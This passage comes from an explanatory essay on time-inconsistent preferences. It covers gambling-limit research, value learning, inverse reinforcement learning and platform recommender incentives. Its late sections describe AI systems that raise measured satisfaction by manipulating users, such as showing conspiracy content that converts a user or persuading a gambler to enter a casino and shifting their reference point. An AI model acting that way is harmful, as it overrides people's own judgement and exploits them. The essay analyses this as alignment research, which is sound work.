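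A gambler can't miss a binding limit the way a gym member can miss a target, so those losses don't apply to the casino, but the doubt about why people accept commitments still does. In the 26-bet experiment, far more people chose loss-exit limits than gain-exit ones, which random error wouldn't produce. People therefore seem to like loss-exit plans, but that doesn't show they want someone to enforce them. A better test would give each person two separate choices, one between a binding loss-exit plan and free play, and the other between a binding gain-exit plan and free play. If the same people accepted both binding plans, a helper could learn little from either acceptance.

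### Sports bettors who could pay to bet less

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, tracked the betting accounts of 444 frequent sports bettors in the United States during the first half of 2024. The median bettor had been wagering 153 dollars a week.

The researchers offered a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid people 2 cents for every dollar they cut from their betting over 30 days. The researchers calculated that people who were content with their future betting would value the bonus at $15.72 on average. The bettors valued it at $17.58, so they would pay the difference of $1.86, or 12%, to bet less. They expected the bonus to reduce their bets by $274, which means they were willing to pay about 0.7 cents to prevent each dollar of betting.

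This is small compared with their misjudgement of the odds. The average bettor expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar wagered. A helper can correct that mistake without favouring either the plan or the later choice.

Brown and colleagues also asked people to predict how much they would bet. The predictions were, if anything, slightly too high, so they gave no sign that people underestimated their future temptation. However, this test can't detect the kind of naivety that matters in the two-bet casino. Loss-exit and gain-exit last equally long on average, so a naive gambler would correctly predict how much they wager in an average evening and be wrong only about which evenings would be long. The Bet Less Bonus has the same limitation, because it pays people to bet less whether they are winning or losing.

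The researchers also made half the bettors type a weekly limit into each of their betting accounts. Anyone who didn't want a limit could type $9,999,999. Among the 200 people who had no difficulty finding the right settings, the limits would have reduced betting by about 3% on average. According to the researchers' model, these people wanted a reduction of 7.7%, and their own statements about how much they would ideally bet implied an even larger one. Many were unsure how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks, which may have discouraged them from setting lower limits, because a weekly limit applies equally to a weekend full of good matches and a weekend of chasing losses.

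Unlike the gym members, people who showed no sign of a self-control problem almost never set a limit that would restrict them. The limits therefore reached the right people but did little to help them. In a policy brief, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2026) call voluntary limits "largely ineffective", which is a fair description of their effect on betting.

Brown and colleagues judge the bettors' welfare by the long-run criterion, which favours choices made in advance. They acknowledge that some economists dispute this criterion, and defend it with evidence that problem gamblers can't properly weigh the consequences when they feel compelled to gamble. But most of their sample scored 2 or lower on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a screening questionnaire on which such scores mean little or no risk, so this defence applies to only a minority of the people they studied. The average score was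 2.89, compared with 6.77 in a separate survey of weekly sports bettors. The modest demand for help in this sample, which was also 96% male and mostly university-educated, may therefore understate the demand among sports bettors in general.

### Limits in real gambling accounts

Gamblers seldom set limits unless someone makes them choose. The first two rows below come from *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a research review. The third comes from a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which tests ways of changing people's behaviour.

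| Gamblers | What they were offered | Share who set a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 50,000 gamblers studied by Auer and colleagues | A voluntary spending limit | 1.31% |
| About 25,000 users of Australian sports and racing sites | A deposit limit, with or without a message about it | 0.71% with the message, 0.08% without |
| About 24,000 bet365 customers with no deposit limit | A pop-up or email inviting them to set one | 3.6% |

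The other gamblers don't necessarily reject their plans. Many may be naive and see no need for a limit. Sophisticated gamblers, who foresee their own behaviour, may not appear in these records at all. A deposit limit can stop people from adding money after a loss, but it can't make them bet again after a win. In the two-bet casino, a sophisticated gambler would therefore rather stay home than enter with only a loss limit.

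A loss limit still helps someone who is going to gamble anyway. A time limit that allowed only one bet would help just as much, because under either limit this gambler leaves after the first bet, win or lose.

People who set limits tend to spend less afterwards. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), who ran the Australian trial, found in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers* that customers with limits reduced their bets and losses compared with customers without them. But these customers chose to set limits, and someone who has decided to cut back might have spent less anyway. People may also set a limit after an unusually expensive month, and they would probably have spent less the next month even without one.

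In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly chose which new customers of a publicly governed gambling operator would be prompted to set a deposit limit. They followed 4,328 people in Finland who mainly played online slots. Over 90 days, those who received the prompt lost about as much as those who didn't. Asking people to set a limit may therefore not reduce their losses. But customers could choose any limit they liked, so the result doesn't rule out that a tight limit would affect someone who wants one.

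The size of a limit may also be weaker evidence of a person's plans than it seems. In online trials with 2,114 UK adults, BIT found that people set lower limits when they had to set one and the form was pre-filled with an amount they could change. The amount was 50 pounds, which BIT describes as relatively arbitrary. If a pre-filled amount can change a gambler's limit, a helper shouldn't treat the limit as an exact record of what the gambler wanted beforehand.

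### People seeking treatment and people who exclude themselves

Some people with gambling problems want to be stopped. In the interviews for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, one person seeking treatment said that a deposit limit prevented further damage when they wanted to chase a bet. Another had repeatedly set limits and then raised them once the waiting period ended. But most of those who weren't seeking treatment had set no limit and said they could control their gambling.

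A stronger measure is self-exclusion, in which a person asks a gambling business not to let them gamble for some time. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a survey that found 49 of 50 popular online operators offered it. But self-exclusion doesn't enforce a loss-exit plan, because it also stops the person from gambling on evenings when they would have won.

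The two-bet casino also doesn't explain why anyone would want self-exclusion. A sophisticated gambler deciding whether to enter already prefers to stay out, so they don't need a ban, and a naive gambler wants to go in. People who exclude themselves presumably expect that they will later want to gamble, and would now prefer that they didn't. Cravings set off by familiar cues could produce that conflict. A helper therefore shouldn't treat self-exclusion by people with an addiction as evidence that other gamblers want someone to enforce their plans.

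Making weaker limits more widely available could harm people who need a stronger measure. BIT's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 6,049 UK adults who gamble saw different versions of a banking app. Every version let people block gambling payments, and some also let them set a spending limit. Three quarters of participants wanted their banks to introduce such tools. But BIT warns that people experiencing moderate or greater harm may choose a limit when they would otherwise have chosen a block.

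### Rules that delay a change of mind

Regulators in several countries already decide which of a gambler's conflicting choices takes effect first. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* currently requires online operators to lower a customer's limit immediately on request, unless a technical failure prevents this. If the customer asks for a higher limit, the operator must wait at least 24 hours, and the customer must then confirm the request.

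Britain has also made limits harder to overlook. Williams's *Changes to customer-led tools* (2025) explains that since 31 October 2025, operators have had to ask new customers to set a limit before their first deposit. Setting one is the default, and customers who refuse must confirm that they don't want one. Those who set a limit type the amount into an empty box, and operators may not suggest a figure, which avoids the problem with BIT's 50 pounds. Since 30 September 2026, every operator has also had to offer a limit on total deposits, regardless of withdrawals. The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) postponed this requirement from June to give operators more time.

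Britain still lets people gamble without a limit. Brown and colleagues report that customers in Norway and Italy have to make a choice about limits when they open an account. This addresses the problem that few people set limits voluntarily, but people who must choose a limit may still choose one too high to restrict them. For example, the bettors discussed earlier could enter $9,999,999.

A delay on increases favours whichever self wants to gamble less, which is not always the earlier one. Suppose a gambler who normally spends 50 pounds a week loses it all, feels disgusted, and cuts the limit to 5. The next morning they calmly decide that 50 was right. The cut took effect at once, but the return to the original plan takes at least another day. A rule that enforced the whole loss-exit plan would also make winners wait before taking their money home, and no regulator would be likely to propose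 that.

A 24-hour delay on raising a deposit limit is effectively binding for one evening. A gambler who has reached the limit and emptied the account can't chase the loss that night. By the next day, the gambler may have accepted the loss and feel less urge to win it back. The gambler can still choose to raise the limit, but then makes that decision in much the same position as when setting it. Over a month, the limit is soft, because a determined gambler only has to wait out the delay and confirm the increase.

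The delay is easiest to justify for people whose urge to gamble passes and who are glad afterwards that they had to wait. A regulator needs a further reason to delay a gambler who fully understands the next bet and still wants it. The reason could be that the delay reduces financial harm, or that the gambler chose the limit knowing about the delay.

### The price of a limit and the price of release

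The gambler who asks for a limit is the planner, so the request is just one more choice made at the door.

Suppose the casino sells a device that enforces both halves of the loss-exit plan. A sophisticated gambler in the two-bet casino would pay up to about 34 cents for it at the door. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations of the 26-bet game, with bets of 50 cents each, some sophisticated gamblers would pay as much as 83 cents to commit to their plan.

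Suppose the casino gives the device away for free and unexpectedly offers to switch it off after the first bet. After a loss, the two-bet gambler would pay up to about $4.80 to be allowed to bet again. After a win, they would pay up to about $5 to be allowed to leave. A researcher who studied this gambler only at the door would conclude that they value being held to the plan, but would conclude that they value being free of it if the study took place only at the table.

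Comparing what gamblers would pay beforehand to be held to a limit with what they would pay later to escape it doesn't settle which choice they truly prefer, because a dollar may not be worth the same to them at both times. Studies of binding limits measure what people want before they start gambling, but not what they would pay to escape, because a limit binds only if nobody sells a release from it.

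Soft limits reveal more because people can override them without penalty. In Heimer and colleagues' study, about one in five of those who reached a soft limit stopped there. They endorsed the limit both when they set it and when they reached it, so a helper could follow both choices. The others asked for a limit and then overrode it. Some of them might have been grateful for a binding limit even while they were losing, and a researcher could find out by asking them at that moment. Without such an answer, a helper who holds them to the limit is still favoring their earlier plan over their later choice.

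## What a system that learns values from behaviour must assume

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour or statements. A friend can ask a losing gambler whether they are glad of a limit, but a value learner may have only a record of bets. It needs both a model that predicts the gambler's choices and a function that defines what its help should achieve. One function could do both jobs if people always chose what was best for them. The gambler doesn't always do that, so the function that predicts the bets differs from the one the system should serve.

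### Predicting the gambler's choices

Suppose the system watches many evenings in the two-bet casino. A common model gives the chance of betting again as

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (value of betting − value of leaving))).

The two values are the gambler's prospect-theory values at that moment, and s measures how reliably the gambler picks the better option. If s is 0, the gambler chooses at random. Our gambler values betting again 6.45 more than leaving after a loss, and 4.30 less than leaving after a win. With s at 0.5, the model predicts that the gambler bets again after 96% of losses and 10% of wins.

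The system must infer α, δ, λ and s, and whether the gambler is naive, by finding the combination that makes the observed choices most probable. Only the decision to enter can reveal naivety here, because naive and sophisticated gamblers choose alike once one bet is left. The casino data also contain only three frequencies, for entering, betting after a win and betting after a loss. These can't determine four unknown numbers, so the system also needs data on bets with other odds and stakes.

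*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in models like this one, the odds of choosing one action over another reveal only the difference between their values. Without further assumptions, choices can't separate what people want from what they believe and how much they discount the future. Someone who didn't distort probabilities but wrongly believed that the chance of winning was 73% after a loss and 27% after a win would behave at the table exactly like our gambler. Researchers can recover beliefs if they already know the goal, for example that a player who is serving wants to win the game, but here the system is still trying to learn the gambler's goal.

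### Choosing what to serve

Suppose the system overcomes these problems and learns the gambler's parameters exactly. He and Zhou write J(t, x; u) for the value that a person at time t in situation x gives to a strategy u. In the casino, t can be the number of bets already played and x the winnings so far. The positions in the earlier sections then become different instructions for the system.

| Position | What the system maximises | After a loss | After a win |
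|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | J(0, 0; u) | Leave | Bet again |
| Follow the later choice | J(t, x; u) at each point, given how the gambler will really act afterwards | Bet again | Leave |
| Require agreement | Nothing, but it ranks one action above another if J(0, 0; u) and J(t, x; u) both do | No ranking | No ranking |
| Weigh the selves | a × J(0, 0; u) + b × J(t, x; u) | Depends on a, b and the unit | Depends on a, b and the unit |
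| Remove probability weighting | The sum of each result's value times its actual probability | Bet again | Leave |
| Protect opportunity | The set of options open to the gambler | Keep both options open | Keep both options open |

Every row is consistent with the same α, δ and λ, so observing more evenings would make the predictions more precise but would not favour one row over another.

Developers can favour the plan or the later choice without noticing. If they train a system to predict what a gambler will do next and help the gambler do it, they are assuming that the later choice shows the true preference. If they instead have the system follow instructions the gambler wrote at home, they are assuming that the plan does.

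Giving the system the gambler's own preferences wouldn't avoid the choice either. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, note that a system that takes its preferences from people could inherit their time inconsistency. In their example, which concerns discounting, such a system might rewrite its goals so that its future versions kept its current discount weights. If a system with the gambler's preferences did the same at the door, it would commit itself to the plan without anyone having decided that the plan should take priority over the later choice.

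### Learning from people who give in to temptation

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose well apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model that drops this assumption. They mention a person who smokes every day but wants to quit. A system could correctly predict each cigarette and still fail to learn what this person values.

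One model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days, worth 3.44, beats 100 dollars in 30 days, worth 3.23. The system calculates the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, random error and naivety, given what the person did.

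Evans and colleagues illustrate this with people walking around a small map to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth reaches the café by a longer path that avoids the shop. If Alice isn't choosing at random, the model infers that she is naive and likes the café more than the shop, but not by enough to resist the shop as she passes it.

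In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of these walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, but they had already seen the walker prefer the café twice. In a second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's without that background. These people favoured false beliefs and ordinary tastes over time inconsistency as explanations, and the model also ranked them higher.

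In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants said the same. With a margin of error of 7 points, that is close to an even split, but it suggests that people don't just count choices.

These experiments compare the model with human judgement, so they can't show that either is right about what someone really wants. Participants may share the model's assumption that a person's preferences are the ones that remain once discounting is removed. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such systems.

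### Why discounting is easier to undo than probability weighting

The assumption is at least natural for discounting. The model stores the value of each outcome separately from the discount, so a helper can set the discount rate k to 0 and keep the values, which favours the 110 dollars. A person asked a month ahead would also favour the 110 dollars, because one extra day of delay matters less when both payments are far off.

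Two ways of identifying the gambler's true preference give different answers. Judging the plans from the casino door, before any bets, favours loss-exit, the plan to leave after losing, but removing the probability weights ranks it last. A system can estimate the gambler's value function v, but it should serve v only if someone decides that the probability weighting is a bias.

Even with discounting, a system may be unable to recover a person's undistorted values from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone who can buy a gym membership and then either exercise or go home. Buying has a value of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, each one step after the last. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so a naive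 person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so they go home.

A second person might enjoy buying the membership (a value of 1), slightly dislike exercising (−1), and get nothing from the results. Like the first person, they would value buying at 1 more than going home, and later value exercising at 1 less than going home. A system that watched both people forever and knew exactly how they discounted couldn't tell them apart. But if it removed the discounting, it should urge the first person to exercise, for a total value of 13, and let the second go home.

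Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where people's actions affect what happens next, two sets of values can produce the same behaviour but call for different behaviour once the discounting changes between one step and the next. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people alike. The proof covers one environment at a time, so observing the same people in other environments might help. Skalse and Abate suggest prospect theory as a subject for further work.

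*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a milder problem that remains when people discount at a constant rate and err only at random. If the system knows the discount rate and how actions change the situation, it can recover a person's values except for a "potential", an adjustment that raises or lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount. The adjustment is harmless because it doesn't change which action is best. The two gym members also differ by such an adjustment, but only if the system keeps the discounting they actually use.

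### Separating goals from errors

All these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn without such an assumption. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. A planner and reward function fit if together they produce the person's behaviour, and any reward function can be made to fit by choosing a suitable planner.

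At least three absurd explanations fit our gambler perfectly:

- The gambler wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The gambler is fully rational and wants, for its own sake, to bet after losses and leave after wins.
- The gambler wants the opposite and always picks the action they like least.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule these three out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the gambler's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three adds only a line or two to such a description. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives an equally simple explanation with the opposite goal.

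A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but only argue that the sensible ones are more complicated. Still, simplicity alone would give a system no grounds for rejecting the absurd ones.

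The assumption that prospect theory describes the gambler rules out these three explanations, since the theory specifies most of the planner. But the theory doesn't distinguish what the gambler wants from the gambler's errors. Probability weighting could be a taste for certain kinds of risk or a flaw in the planner. Betting after a loss could be what the gambler wants at that point, or a failure to carry out what the gambler wanted all along.

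Even a system that can interview a gambler needs an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, which includes what a gambler would say when asked, but it still needs a rule about which answers to trust. They call such rules "normative assumptions" and think that people already share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

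They also suggest looking at how someone reaches a decision. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She might call because she wants to win and her cards are probably better, or because she wants Bob to feel flattered by winning and his confidence suggests that he will. Her reasoning would show which goal she has, if we could interpret it. Similar evidence might show whether a losing gambler still thinks about the evening as a whole, but a helper would then have to decide whether the gambler should.

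### Platforms that learn from impulsive use

Many online services make the simplest assumption, that what people do is what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these services to a party host who sees you finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when you were hoping someone would take it away. In their model, the platform is run to make its users happy, but its operators can observe only how long they stay.

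Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side takes the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective side wants. The reflective side still wants more with probability q. While it does, an item gives it an average benefit b, and the time would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average:

- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
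- value to the reflective side = (b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table gives some results when b is 2 and W is 1.

| p | q | Items viewed | Value to the reflective side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the last two rows, users view 10 items on average, but one group gets nothing from the visit and the other gets a lot. A platform that raises p to keep people longer will see steady growth until p passes 5/6, when the reflective side decides to stop visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly quit.

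In the two-bet casino, average playing time is even less informative, because it is the same whether the gambler follows the plan or reverses it.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say such a user has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective side's preferences as the "actual" ones. This choice is easier to accept for someone who keeps watching videos after losing interest than for the gambler, whose plan calls for another bet after a win.

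*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) relies on the same division. It argues that clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, so ranking systems learn reactive behaviour. The gambler's data could be skewed in a similar way, since most of the choices happen at the table.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks whether users can correct the system themselves. In this model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds users for 10 minutes and a more rewarding one for 4, and they always open the rewarding one. They must then open the tempting item less than 40% of the time to make it less profitable for the platform than the rewarding one. This means giving up some enjoyment now for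 better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the platform's aim.

Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users must look. This helps people who reflect before they click. A gambler, however, would press "no more bets after a loss" on arrival but not after losing, so a system would still have to decide which choice shows the gambler's true preference.

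### When the system can change who is choosing

If a system can influence people as well as watch and advise them, what it shows them affects which preferences they end up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and, by his initial preferences, rates the first exposure −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

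A more general proof covers cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can permanently switch a person from the first to the second. If the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch. Nobody has to program the system to manipulate people, because changing a person's preferences is another way to raise total satisfaction.

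The gambler's tastes don't change during the evening. But Carroll and colleagues let a person's "cognitive state" include anything that affects how they evaluate an action, so being at the door, being 10 dollars up and being 10 dollars down can count as three different states. Suppose a system scores each evening by the value the gambler gives their last decision at the time they make it. If the gambler stays home, the score is 0. If the gambler places the first bet and the system then helps them do whatever they want, the score is 8.91 after a win and −6.92 after a loss, or about +1.00 on average.

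The gambler at the door values that same evening at −3.32. The system gets a higher figure because it uses valuations made later, when winners already have their 10 dollars for certain and losers still have an even chance of getting back to zero. It would therefore score better by persuading a sophisticated gambler to enter the casino, against the gambler's judgement, and then doing whatever the gambler later wanted.

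The system could do better still by influencing the reference point. If it persuades a gambler who has lost 10 dollars to write off the loss and count from the money left, the gambler will go home with a score of 0 instead of −6.92. If winners keep comparing their money with what they brought, their score stays at 8.91 and the average rises to 4.46. Even if the bet wins with probability 0.465, the average score is 4.14, although the gambler loses an average of 70 cents per bet. Writing off a loss may be good for the gambler, but the system would encourage it for the same reason that it encouraged the first bet.

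Anyone who uses these scores assumes that value means the same in every state. The gambler's choices can't establish this, but a developer who adds up satisfaction over time has to assume it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Rewards changing the person |
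| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Doesn't count improvements the system could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May leave the system little to do |
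| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may find the result worse than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

If the system starts when the gambler is at the casino door, initial reward corresponds roughly to following the plan, and real-time reward to following the later choice. Removing probability weighting is a kind of privileged reward. Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent the system from influencing him either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even after he comes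 to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. If the numbers in Bob's case stay the same but the story changes, the influence can seem welcome, for example if the system is introducing him to something worthwhile. Because the same mathematics fits both stories, a developer can't use it to decide which of Bob's preferences to serve.

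ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, comes closest to requiring agreement between selves. After the gambler loses the first bet, doing nothing means that the gambler bets again. The planner would want the system to intervene, but the gambler at the table wouldn't, so the system must not intervene. If the casino instead closes the gambler's account after a loss unless the system asks for it to stay open, doing nothing sends the gambler home, and the same rule forbids the system to ask. The gambler's preferences are the same in both cases, so the casino's default determines whether the gambler bets again.
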